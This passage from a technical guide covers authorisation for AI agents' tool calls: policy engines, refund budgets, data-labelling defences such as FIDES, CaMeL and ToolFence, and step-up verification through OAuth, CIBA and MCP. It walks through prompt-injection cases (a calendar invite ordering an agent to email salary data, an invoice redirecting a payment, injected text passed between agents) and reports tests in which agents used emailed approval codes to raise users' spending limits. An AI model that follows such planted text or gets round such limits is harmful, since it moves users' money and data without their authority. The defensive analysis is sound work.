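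| Gateway in front of the tools | The name, arguments and login token of every call that crosses it, from any agent | The user's task and what the agent has read, unless the agent's software passes them on; calls by other routes |
| Service that owns the data | The current record and every request for it, whatever the route | Often everything about the caller except the credential |

Surapani and colleagues distinguish six places to put a policy check. They find that checks nearer the model have more context but less power to stop an action, while those nearer the resource have less context but more power. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains text telling the agent to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A gateway at the mail service receives only a valid token and an external recipient, so it must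 either block all external mail or let this message through. A guard in the agent's software can compare the email with the user's task and the source of the request, and refuse to send it. However, only the mail service's own check can stop a message that bypasses the guard, so Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers of checks.

The gateway Baran describes can only block or allow a call, whereas a hook in the proxy between the application and the model can also edit the request. For instance, it can remove the refund tool from the list the model receives, so the model is unlikely to plan to use it. This reduces bad attempts but does not enforce the policy, since an agent could assemble its own list. Every call therefore still needs a check.

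As Kodathala's test with duplicate tools showed, a gateway does not protect anything the agent can reach by another route. If the agent's machine also holds the payment key, the agent can issue a refund without going through the gateway. The shop should therefore keep the key only on the gateway and block direct connections from the agent's machine to the processor. A hook also has gaps. The one Palumbo and colleagues built covers the agent framework's tools and common web libraries, but not code that opens a raw network connection.

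### A contest with a $5,000 prize

The Open Agent Passport is a specification for checking tool calls before they run. Each agent has a signed credential, its passport, which lists the kinds of action it may take and the limits on them. An engine compares every call with the passport and a set of rules, then signs a record of the decision. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the design and a public test of it. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which makes the product and ran the test.

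In a contest with five tiers, each with a different policy, participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. By March 2026 the contest had produced 4,437 authorisation decisions over 1,151 sessions. In the easiest tier, whose policy permitted nearly everything, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%), compared with none of 879 in the hardest, which had a restrictive policy and a $5,000 prize.

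The first figure mostly reflects the model's behaviour rather than the policy engine's. In the easiest tier, the engine denied only 5 of the 586 calls it received, and in about 200 other attempts the model never proposed a transfer. Participants, whose goal in the game was to persuade the model, therefore did so in about three-quarters of attempts.

The two groups are hard to compare. Participants chose their own tiers, and Uchibeke writes that the hardest tier attracted more persistent attackers, although the median attempt took two turns in both groups. More persistent attackers would make the engine's record more impressive, but the difference between the policies is a bigger problem. Uchibeke describes the restrictive policy as "zero capabilities, $0 limit". Taken literally, this denies every transfer, including honest ones, which a bank could do by switching transfers off. Elsewhere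 the paper contradicts this description, saying that the policy allowed transfers to listed recipients within set limits, which would have been a much better test. Uchibeke gives success rates only for the easiest and hardest tiers, even though nearly 2,000 of the decisions came from the three in between, where the policies may have been closer to one that a bank could use.

The zero is still evidence that nobody found a way around the enforcement point. In 150 cases in the hardest tier, the engine received a malformed call it could not evaluate, and it failed closed each time. But most participants relied on persuasion, so the contest was a weaker test of attacks on the software itself.

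Zero successes also do not prove that the true rate is zero. If each attempt had the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the probability of 879 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^879. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the data cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/879) ≈ 0.0034

That is about 0.34%, or one success in roughly 290 attempts. The attempts were probably not independent, because one person could repeat the same idea several times, so 879 attempts provide less information than the formula assumes. A fixed rule also doesn't fail at random. If its code is correct, it blocks every forbidden transfer, but someone who finds a bug may succeed every time.

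The median decision took 53 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 77, a negligible delay for a refund. These times exclude network travel time between the agent and APort's servers. Evaluating the rules took about 15 of the 53 milliseconds, and looking up the passport and signing the record took most of the rest.

### Two research systems

PCAS, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, produces a version of an existing agent in which a monitor checks every action against a set of formal rules before it runs. The rules can refer to earlier events as well as to the action itself. For instance, one rule forbids changing a retail order unless the agent has looked the order up and is using the order's original payment method.

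The paper's main result is that compliance with company policy rose from 48% to 93% with the monitor. The researchers chose six customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, each likely to provoke a particular violation. In one, a customer who has booked a flight by accident keeps rewording the reason to get a cancellation that the airline's rules do not allow. Three models attempted each task five times with the monitor and five times without it, for a total of 90 trials in each condition. The models passed 43 trials without the monitor, when their prompts included the policy, and 84 with it, when they had no written policy, only the monitor's refusals and explanations.

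These figures are pass rates for whole tasks. None of the six failures under the monitor was a policy violation, and in some the model left out a passenger or chose the wrong payment method. The 48% comes from tasks picked for their difficulty, so it does not estimate how often agents break rules in general. In the later version of the paper, the researchers renamed the system FORGE and ran all 164 airline and retail tasks, this time leaving the written policy in the prompt in both conditions. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. These smaller gains are a better guide to what a business could expect in everyday work. The monitor's median decision took less than a millisecond.

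In a third test in that version, agents researching drug safety were told which of them could query a US Food and Drug Administration database. Without the monitor, they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. When the monitor enforced the rules, they made none and still completed every trial correctly.

A fixed policy has to cover everything an agent might legitimately do. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) narrows the permissions to each task. For each user request, a language model drafts rules that allow only the tools and arguments the task seems to need. Ordinary software then checks each tool call, applying prohibitions first and blocking anything that no rule allows.

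An agent may need more permissions partway through a task. If a user asks it to carry out the to-do list in an email, for example, the tools it needs depend on what the email says. The model can propose new rules after reading the email, but an attacker's text may have influenced the proposal. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can prove whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. Changes that allow no new calls take effect automatically, and the rest need approval. In the tests, 6% of changes needed approval.

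Shi and colleagues tested their own system, Progent, on two public benchmarks with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of prompt injections succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these tests, the system approved every expansion automatically, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the expansions, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

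A competing team repeated part of this work in *Bounded Agents*, which compares its own system with Progent on AgentDojo, using hand-written policies for Progent. No attack succeeded against either system, and under attack they completed similar shares of the banking tasks (59.7% for Progent and 58.8% for the *Bounded Agents* system). But the benchmark has become easier as models have improved. When Kodathala ran its banking attacks on two 2026 models with no defence, none succeeded. Progent's percentages are therefore better evidence that the design works than of how much protection it would add to a current model.

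### What the rules let through

An engine enforces only the rules somebody wrote, using the facts it receives. A customer who falsely claims that a $40 item arrived broken satisfies every condition of rule 1. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product among several valid choices. The rules can limit the loss from such actions but cannot identify them.

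A policy engine makes wrong decisions when the facts it receives are wrong. Uchibeke's example refund policy requires a reason code from an approved list. If the model supplies the code, passing the check shows only that the model picked one on the list. The airline rule in PCAS has a similar weakness. It takes the reason for a cancellation from the conversation, so a customer who knows which reasons qualify can give one from the start.

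Missing facts can be just as harmful. If a rule forbids refunds to accounts marked as fraudulent and the fraud service sends nothing, the rule may never apply. Baran notes that even renaming a field in a tool can stop a rule from finding the value it was meant to check. Refusing an action whenever a required fact is missing avoids a silent approval, but a renamed field could then stop every refund until someone repairs the rule.

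Saltzer and Schroeder's point that wrongful refusals are noticed sooner than wrongful permissions also applies to gaps in the rules. Customers will complain if no rule permits exchanges, but nothing looks wrong if a rule permits store credit without a limit. Default denial does not protect the shop from an overly broad permission, so it is worth searching the log for unusual approvals as well as refusals.

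### Cumulative limits

Rule 2 sends a $4,000 refund to a manager, but 40 refunds of $100 on the same order would each satisfy rule 1. Rule 3 would stop them only once the total exceeded the price. The Open Agent Passport has this weakness because it judges each call separately. Uchibeke acknowledges the problem and plans to add running totals in the next version.

A cumulative limit, or budget, closes the gap. Suppose the shop lets the agent refund at most $250 per customer in any 30 days without approval. Let *S* be the total that the agent has already refunded to the customer in that period and *a* the new amount. The engine allows the refund only if *S* + *a* ≤ 250, and otherwise escalates it. For a customer who has had no recent refunds and whose requests all satisfy rule 1:

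| Request | Total before | Total if allowed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | $100 | Allow |
| $100 | $100 | $200 | Allow |
| $100 | $200 | $300 | Escalate |
| $40 | $200 | $240 | Allow |

The escalated request does not count towards the total unless a manager approves it, so the later $40 refund still fits. Splitting the $4,000 would now yield at most $250 before a person saw the case. The 30 days should run backwards from each request, because if the total reset on the first of the month, a customer could collect $250 just before midnight and another $250 just after.

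Cedar stores nothing between requests, so the shop's code has to keep the total and supply it as part of the context. This is easy to get wrong when requests arrive together. If the total is $200 and two $50 refunds arrive at the same moment, each check reads $200, calculates $250 and allows the refund, so the customer ends up with $300. To prevent this, the code must check the total and reserve the new amount in one step that no other request can interrupt. The code releases the reservation if the payment fails, but should keep it while the outcome is unknown. Zhou and Zhang point out that the guarantee behind the session budgets in *Bounded Agents* also assumes that the system admits actions one at a time.

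A limit per customer does not stop someone who controls many accounts. Someone with 20 accounts, each with a genuine order, could get up to 20 × $250 = $5,000 in refunds without approval. A second budget of, say, $2,000 a day for the whole agent would cap that loss. But an attacker, or a busy day after a faulty delivery, could use up that budget and send every later refund that day to a manager. The shop has to set the budget by weighing the loss it could absorb against the number of cases its staff could review.

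Budgets are simplest for money because amounts can be added up. Surapani and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with information, found that cumulative limits were the least satisfied of their seven requirements for authorising agents. An agent might be allowed to read each of several records but not to combine them into a profile of one person, and they found no mechanism that limits such combinations according to the task. Even for money, the total must include every tool that gives away something of value, or a customer who has used up the refund budget can ask for store credit instead.

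## Tracking what influenced an action

Request D can pass identity and policy checks and still send money to a thief. The account number came from the invoice, which someone outside the company wrote. A policy engine that receives only a function name, an account number and an amount cannot determine where the account number came from.

A list of known payees would stop D, as it did in Kodathala's banking test. However, many risky tool-call arguments have no such list, and a list does not show whether an outsider's text made the agent choose the wrong payee from it. The shop records who delegated authority to whom, but Surapani and colleagues argue that the check at the tool call also needs a record of where the content behind the call came from, which the shop lacks.

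The second record matters because a source can be useful without having any authority. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between settling a choice that a permission leaves open and expanding the permission. In their example, an assistant is allowed to send a report to a partner company's contact. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, which settles the choice. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, that would expand the permission, and only someone with authority over the report can approve it. The new account in D would also be an expansion.

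### Fixing the plan before reading

One way to limit an outsider's influence is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything an outsider wrote. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on this kind of separation. In one of them, plan-then-execute, the model turns the user's request into a fixed list of tool calls, which the agent then carries out. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email the schedule to the boss's address. Text hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

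For D, the plan might be to read the invoice and pay the account it gives. An injection could not add a third step, such as exporting the customer list, but it could still redirect the payment because the plan takes the account number from the invoice. A better plan would get the account number from the shop's supplier directory, but plan-then-execute does not ensure that the model writes that plan.

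The dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The system stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without receiving the contents. In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes the whole task as a short program, including the calls to the quarantined model.

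*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyses agents that give up their sending tool partway through a task. Assuming that each injection consists of a single call, only the version that gives up the tool before first reading untrusted text is secure regardless of how the model responds to that text.

### Labelling every value

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and calculates a label for everything derived from it. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks a value as trusted or untrusted, and anything made from a mixture of the two is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read a value. If Ann, Ben and Cy may read one document, and Ben, Cy and Di may read another, then only the people on both lists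 may read a text that combines them:

{Ann, Ben, Cy} ∩ {Ben, Cy, Di} = {Ben, Cy}

Nobody can reliably trace which parts of the context a model used, so FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything in the context. A single outside email would therefore make all later output untrusted. To prevent this, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables, as in the dual LLM pattern, and puts only the variable names in the planning model's context. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels. For example, it might require a message's recipient to be trusted but allow an untrusted body.

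CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, combines labels with code-then-execute. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains, the privileged model uses only the user's request to write a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. When the program calls a tool, a short policy function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

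Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. If the program passes an account number from an invoice to the payment function, the check can detect this and reject the program before it calls any tool. One of their rules forbids sending money if untrusted data has affected the recipient or the amount.

### Request D with labels

Suppose the bookkeeper writes "Pay Northfield's invoice" and the privileged model produces this program:

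```
invoice = read_document("invoice.pdf")
bill = quarantined_model("find the account and amount", invoice)
pay(account = bill.account, amount = bill.amount)
```

It would run as follows:

1. The interpreter labels the bookkeeper's request as trusted.
2. The document tool returns the invoice, and the code around the tool labels the text untrusted because an outsider wrote it. The account number gets its label here, before any model reads it.
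3. The quarantined model extracts the account and the amount, and both inherit the untrusted label. Instructions hidden in the invoice can change these two values but cannot add a tool call.
4. The program calls the payment function. A rule requires the account to be trusted, so the enforcement point refuses the payment.

The rule from *CaMeLoT* would also object to the amount, which would block honest invoices too. The shop could instead accept an amount from an invoice if it is no higher than the amount on the shop's own purchase order. It could then get the account from its supplier directory:

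```
account = supplier_directory("Northfield")
pay(account = account, amount = bill.amount)
```

The account is now trusted, because both the directory and the name "Northfield" are trusted. If the program had taken the name from the invoice, FIDES would label the account untrusted, since a tool's result inherits the labels of its arguments. This is sensible because a false invoice could name another supplier in the directory.

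The directory also needs protection. If the agent could copy an account number from an invoice into the directory, the next lookup would return the thief's number with a trusted label. Changes to bank details should therefore go through a separate process, in which someone calls the supplier on a phone number already on file. If Northfield has changed banks, the payment has to wait for that call.

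*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a later system, uses permissions that specify which sources may supply each argument. A model drafts the permissions from the user's request, without seeing any untrusted text. A permission can require a sensitive argument to match a value in the request or to come from a particular tool's output. Ordinary code then checks each call. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a certain bill, and a message from elsewhere suggests a different account. ToolFence allows payment to the account in the bill and blocks payment to the other one.

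But in D, the suspect account is in the invoice. If the permission named the invoice as the source of the account, ToolFence would allow the payment. Knowing where an account number came from helps only if the shop has decided that invoices may not determine which account is paid.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built. It simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The original version has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, each of which pairs a task with an attacker's goal. In one banking task, the agent has to pay a bill saved as a file, and one of the attacker's goals is to get the agent to send money to the attacker's account. Code grades each run by checking the final state of the simulated systems, because an injection that fooled the agent might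 also fool a model used as the grader.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a simple defence, in which the model chose its tools before reading any untrusted data. This reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. In 17% of the security cases, however, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. D has the same problem, since the task and the attack both require the payment tool.

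Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with the same model. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

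Attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without checks and never against FIDES with checks. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers rejected these after inspecting them. More importantly, they labelled a field untrusted if the benchmark contained an attack there. A company has no such guide to where attacks will come from, so the result shows only that the checks work when the labels are right.

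FIDES greatly reduced the number of tasks completed, especially in banking, but the reduction was smaller with a stronger model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

CaMeL's original evaluation was more encouraging. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises it as eliminating nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. When Li and colleagues ran CaMeL in 2026 alongside their own system, it stopped every attack on all four models they used but completed far fewer tasks. These are their results with Qwen3-max:

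| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 6.3 s |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% | 81.7 s |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% | 10.3 s |

The times come from a subset of 200 runs. Li and colleagues had a stake in the outcome of the comparison, and none of their four models was among the strongest of 2026. A weak model may hurt CaMeL more than most defences, because CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program without seeing the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested an extension of CaMeL on five models and found that the loss in completed tasks tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest. Their co-author Ilia Shumailov had also worked on CaMeL. Li and colleagues did not test FIDES, so its 2025 results with older models remain the main evidence for it.

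On the ASB benchmark with Llama 3.3 70B, ToolFence let 5.1% of attacks through when it checked the source of arguments and 24.0% when it did not. The agent completed almost the same share of tasks under attack in both cases.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

An agent cannot always plan its actions before reading the data it will work with. If the bookkeeper asks it to deal with the morning's post, it doesn't know whether to pay, reply or file until it has read the letters. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks as dependent on data in this way, but only 5% of its workspace tasks.

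FIDES allows a limited exception. The quarantined model can answer a yes-or-no question or choose from a fixed list, and a policy can let the planning model act on the answer. For example, the planning model could be told that a letter contains an invoice without receiving the text. A yes or no carries only one bit, too little to convey a new instruction. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so their results do not show how much it would help.

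Even a one-bit answer can do harm. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that answers yes or no to whether a confidential draft is approved for release. Keeping an answer short does not give it more authority. The shop could use an invoice to determine that a letter is a bill, but not to establish that Northfield's new bank details are genuine.

ToolFence deals with unexpected steps by asking a separate model whether the user's request requires them. In the ASB test, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8% without these checks, while the success rate of attacks barely changed. The drawback is that a model is again deciding what to allow. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker can spread instructions over several records so that a harmful step looks necessary for the task.

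### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels can only become more restrictive as data combines, so a long task can leave the agent with no data it may act on. This explains the ordinary agent's fall from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking. Many of those tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, and the policy blocked payments once the file was in the context.

More precise labels help by separating the trusted parts of an input from the untrusted parts. For example, a mail server can authenticate a sender's address, so the address may be trusted even when the message is not. A company could also upgrade a document to trusted when a classifier finds no injection in it. This would let more tasks go through, but the guarantee would be no stronger than the classifier.

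Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) avoids tracking individual values and looks at the whole session instead. It lists three properties:

- the agent processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these within a session. If it needs all three and cannot restart with an empty context, it should act only under supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

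The agent in D has all three properties, since it reads an outsider's invoice, has access to the shop's accounts and can send money. The agent in B has them too, because the customer's message is also an untrusted input. Having a manager approve every $40 refund would be excessive, but a policy engine that permits only small refunds to the original card could reasonably count as validation. For D, the shop could limit payments to accounts in the supplier directory. In a similar example from Meta, an email agent may write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

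The rule is easy to apply when designing an agent, because nobody has to label any data. But it treats a session that has only read a harmless invoice the same as one that is about to pay an account listed on that invoice. Meta also warns that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Writing the rules and keeping the labels

For each tool, someone has to decide how far to trust its output and which sources may supply each sensitive argument. The document tool is fairly easy, but a customer database might hold names that customers typed, notes from staff and balances that the shop's software calculated. These need different labels, even in the same record.

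Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules about data, partly because any choice among the many possible rules would have been arbitrary. Their experiments could still test whether an injection changed the plan. A shop that ran CaMeL this way would have no protection in D, because the original program would run as written and pay the account on the invoice. ToolFence reduces the work of writing rules by having a model draft the permissions, but this again risks missing something the user meant.

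Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction. The first two agents handled it as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. The third agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outside address.

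Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving planner never sees the untrusted text. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. The small difference between separate CaMeLs and multi-CaMeL suggests that the benchmark rarely tests the weakness that multi-CaMeL fixes. If the shop's invoice agent wrote to its payments agent in plain sentences, D could exploit this weakness directly.

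### False content without instructions

An outsider can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. An invoice might charge for 50 boxes when only 40 arrived. The amount is untrusted, but the shop needs it to pay the invoice, and a rule that accepts any amount up to the purchase order total would accept this one. Comparing the invoice with the delivery record would catch the error, whether an agent or a person processed the invoice.

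False content is harder to deal with when no independent record exists. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing that manipulates a model into recommending that hotel. Isolating the model that reads the listings does not help, because the attacker only wants to change its answer.

Attackers can also mislead an agent gradually. AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks, spreads misleading text across several records that the agent reads during a task. When Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-max, 76.3% of these attacks succeeded with no defence, 35.2% with CaMeL and 29.4% with ToolFence. Both defences had stopped every AgentDojo attack with the same model.

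Information labelled as trusted can still be wrong. In another test, ToolFence allowed five of 285 unauthorised actions, all from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The shop's bookkeeper could make the same mistake by copying an account number from a fake email into the request. The system would then label the number as trusted because it came from the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper would have to call the supplier to discover the mistake.

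## Step-up verification before a risky action

A login shows who started a session, but the session may continue for hours after that person has walked away. If a customer signs in at 9:00 and leaves a laptop unlocked, someone else could use it to make request C at 14:00, and every check on the session would still pass. Step-up verification requires fresh or stronger proof of identity before a risky action. For example, the customer might have to unlock a phone with a fingerprint before the shop sends $4,000 to a new bank account.

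Step-up verification also differs from approval. It establishes that the right person is present now, whereas approval records that someone entitled to decide agrees to a particular action. A customer can prove who they are without seeing the details of a refund, and a thief can agree to one. One tap on a phone can do both if the phone verifies its owner and the screen describes the refund. In C, the customer's tap would still not replace the manager's approval, because customers cannot approve their own payouts.

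Agents make old logins a bigger problem. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) points out that an agent's connection can last for days, that the agent often works unattended, and that a task paused in the evening may resume the next morning using the previous day's login. WorkOS sells login software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its description fits most agents that run in the background.

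### Refusing until the proof is fresh

OAuth is a family of standards that lets people give a program limited access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. An authorisation server checks the person's identity and issues an access token, which the program presents to other services. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, added a way for a service to refuse a valid token because the authentication behind it is too old or too weak. The standard is also known as RFC 9470. For request C, it would work like this:

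1. The agent's software asks the refund service to pay $4,000 and presents the customer's token.
2. The service checks when and how the customer last authenticated. It refuses the request and returns an error that gives the maximum age of the authentication in seconds, the acceptable methods, or both.
3. The agent's software opens the authorisation server's page in the customer's browser and passes on these requirements.
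4. The customer authenticates again, and the server issues a new token that records the new time and method.
5. The agent's software repeats the request with the new token.
6. The service checks the new token and lets the request continue.

The check on age is a subtraction:

time now − time of last authentication ≤ maximum age

A login at 9:00 is 18,000 seconds old by 14:00, so a service with a limit of 300 seconds would refuse the request. Programs routinely renew their tokens without involving the user, but renewal does not change the recorded time of authentication, so an agent cannot use it to make an old login look recent.

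The standard defines the messages, but each service decides when to send them. It does not rank authentication methods, so the shop has to list the ones it accepts. If the customer cannot meet the requirement, the authorisation server should return an error. Otherwise it might keep issuing tokens that the service has already rejected, and the agent's software would loop. Bertocci and Campbell also warn that a refusal can show an attacker which users are worth targeting, for example if the service demands stronger proof only from administrators.

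### Sending the request to the person's own device

RFC 9470 works well when the customer is sitting at a browser, but many people who use agents are doing something else. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, describe a protocol for reaching them on another device. The protocol, usually called CIBA, predates the current generation of agents. One of its original uses was to let a call-centre worker verify a caller through the caller's own phone. With an agent, the steps are:

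1. The shop's software sends the authorisation server an identifier for the customer and asks it to verify them.
2. The server returns a request number and an expiry time, which is 120 seconds in the specification's example. It then contacts the customer's phone.
3. The customer authenticates on the phone and accepts or refuses the request.
4. Meanwhile, the shop's software checks for an answer every few seconds or waits for the server to send one. The agent can work on something else.
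5. If the customer accepted, the server issues a token. If not, the software learns that the customer refused or that the request expired.

The identifier in step 1 should come from the login session rather than from the model.

A stranger who knows a customer's phone number might also try to trigger prompts until the customer accepts one. To prevent this, CIBA lets the server require a user code, a secret the customer must give to start each request. This works badly if the customer types the code into a chat with an agent, because a compromised agent could keep it and start further requests. CIBA also allows a short message, such as a random code, to appear on both devices. The customer can then confirm that the prompt belongs to their current conversation, but a random code contains no information about the refund.

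Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, provide a way to carry the details. Ordinary OAuth permissions, called scopes, are short labels such as "refund", which cannot express an amount or a destination. Under this standard, RFC 9396, a program can attach a structured description. For C it might be:

```
{
  "type": "shop_refund",
  "order": "58213",
  "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "4000.00" },
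  "destination": "bank account ending 7731"
}
```

The authorisation server uses the description to ask for the customer's consent and attaches the granted details to the token. A CIBA request can include such a description, so the customer could prove their identity and see the refund on the same screen.

The combination can fail if the server supports only CIBA. A server that supports RFC 9396 must reject a description with an unknown type or unknown fields, but a CIBA server must ignore any parameter it does not recognise, so it could drop the whole description and ask the customer a vague question. The shop can protect itself by refusing the refund if the token comes back without the details. Programs also have no standard way to find out which details a service expects. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft for a future standard, proposes one, along with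 an error message for requests whose details are insufficient. The shop can do without this if it runs both the agent and the refund service.

### Support in agent software

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional and does not list RFC 9470, CIBA or RFC 9396 among the standards it builds on.

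The MCP specification's "Step-Up Authorization Flow" deals with missing permissions. If a token does not allow the agent to write files, for instance, the tool's server returns an error naming the missing scope. The client (the application that runs the agent) then requests a new token with the old scopes and the missing one. WorkOS warns that developers are likely to confuse this with a check that the person is still there. The shop could require a special scope for large refunds, but MCP gives it no standard way to demand a fresh login before the customer grants the scope. Once granted, the scope would also cover the next large refund. Worse, a client that responded to an old login by requesting more scopes would widen the agent's access when nobody may be watching.

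Some clients have not even supported the flow for granting missing permissions. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reported in February that the only way to add a permission was to log out and grant consent again.

MCP lets a server pause a task to ask the person for input (elicitation). The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two modes. In form mode, the answer passes through the client, so servers must not use it to collect passwords or payment credentials. In URL mode, the person opens a web page, and the client does not receive what they enter there. The server must confirm that the person who opens the page is the one who made the paused request. Otherwise, someone could send the link to a colleague and benefit from the colleague's login. AWS supports both modes in its gateway for agents and describes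 authentication as the typical use of URL mode.

A web page of this kind is a practical place for step-up verification, because the shop can require a new login there whatever the client supports. WorkOS's *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026), a guide to building this with the company's own product, has the tool return an ordinary link instead of acting, and the agent passes the link to the user. The page compares the age of the user's last authentication with the limit for the action and requires a new one if necessary. It checks again when the user clicks "approve", since the user may have left the page open for some time. If the login has no recorded time, the page treats it as too old. The agent only passes a request number back and forth.

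According to WorkOS, this approach is necessary because few MCP clients can handle the RFC 9470 error mid-session. WorkOS adds that its own login service does not document a maximum age for the type of request MCP clients make, so even a client that handled the error could not enforce a maximum age.

At least one agent toolkit supports CIBA. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* shows how a developer can attach it to a single tool, such as one that trades shares, so that the tool runs only after the user accepts a prompt. Auth0 sells the toolkit and gives no results from its use. In its example, the developer's code generates the prompt, inserts a value from the tool call, and requests only a general permission to trade. Effect binding addresses the separate problem of whether the user's approval covers the exact trade that follows.

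### Proof that the agent cannot supply

A second factor, such as a code or a device, helps because a thief who has stolen the password probably does not have it. When an agent makes the request, the shop also has to consider what the agent could obtain. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) propose testing a factor by assuming that an attacker completely controls the agent, including its memory, tools, the accounts it can use and the machine it runs on. The factor is independent of the agent only if the attacker still cannot read a valid response, produce one, or answer on the person's behalf.

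| Proof | What a compromised agent could do | Independent? |
|---|---|---|
| A "yes" in the chat | Write the "yes" itself if it can post in that channel, or accept one from somebody else there | No |
| A code sent by email | Read the code if it has access to the mailbox | Only if it cannot read the mailbox and the person enters the code on a separate page |
| A code from the person's phone, typed into the chat | Read the code when it arrives and use it for another action before it expires | No |
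| A passkey on the agent's machine | Use the passkey, or control the screen on which the person confirms | No |
| A passkey on the person's phone | Nothing, unless it also controls the phone or can register a passkey of its own | Yes |

A passkey is a secret key, stored on a device, that signs a one-time challenge from the service. The service holds only a matching public key, so nobody can steal the passkey from the service or reuse an old signature. This makes passkeys stronger than codes, but they don't help much if they are on a machine the attacker controls. Kodathala and colleagues make the same point about authenticator apps, whose codes give no protection if the agent can read the secret that generates them.

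The same proof can be independent of one agent but not of another. The shop's agent cannot read Dana's email, so a code sent there and entered on the shop's website would be independent of that agent. But Dana may also have a personal AI assistant that sorts the mail and asks for refunds, and it could read the code as soon as it arrived. In November, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) and Jungco's *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* (2026) reported controlled tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale. In those tests, nine of ten frontier models used approval codes sent by email to raise the spending limits that users had set on crypto wallets such as Circle's.

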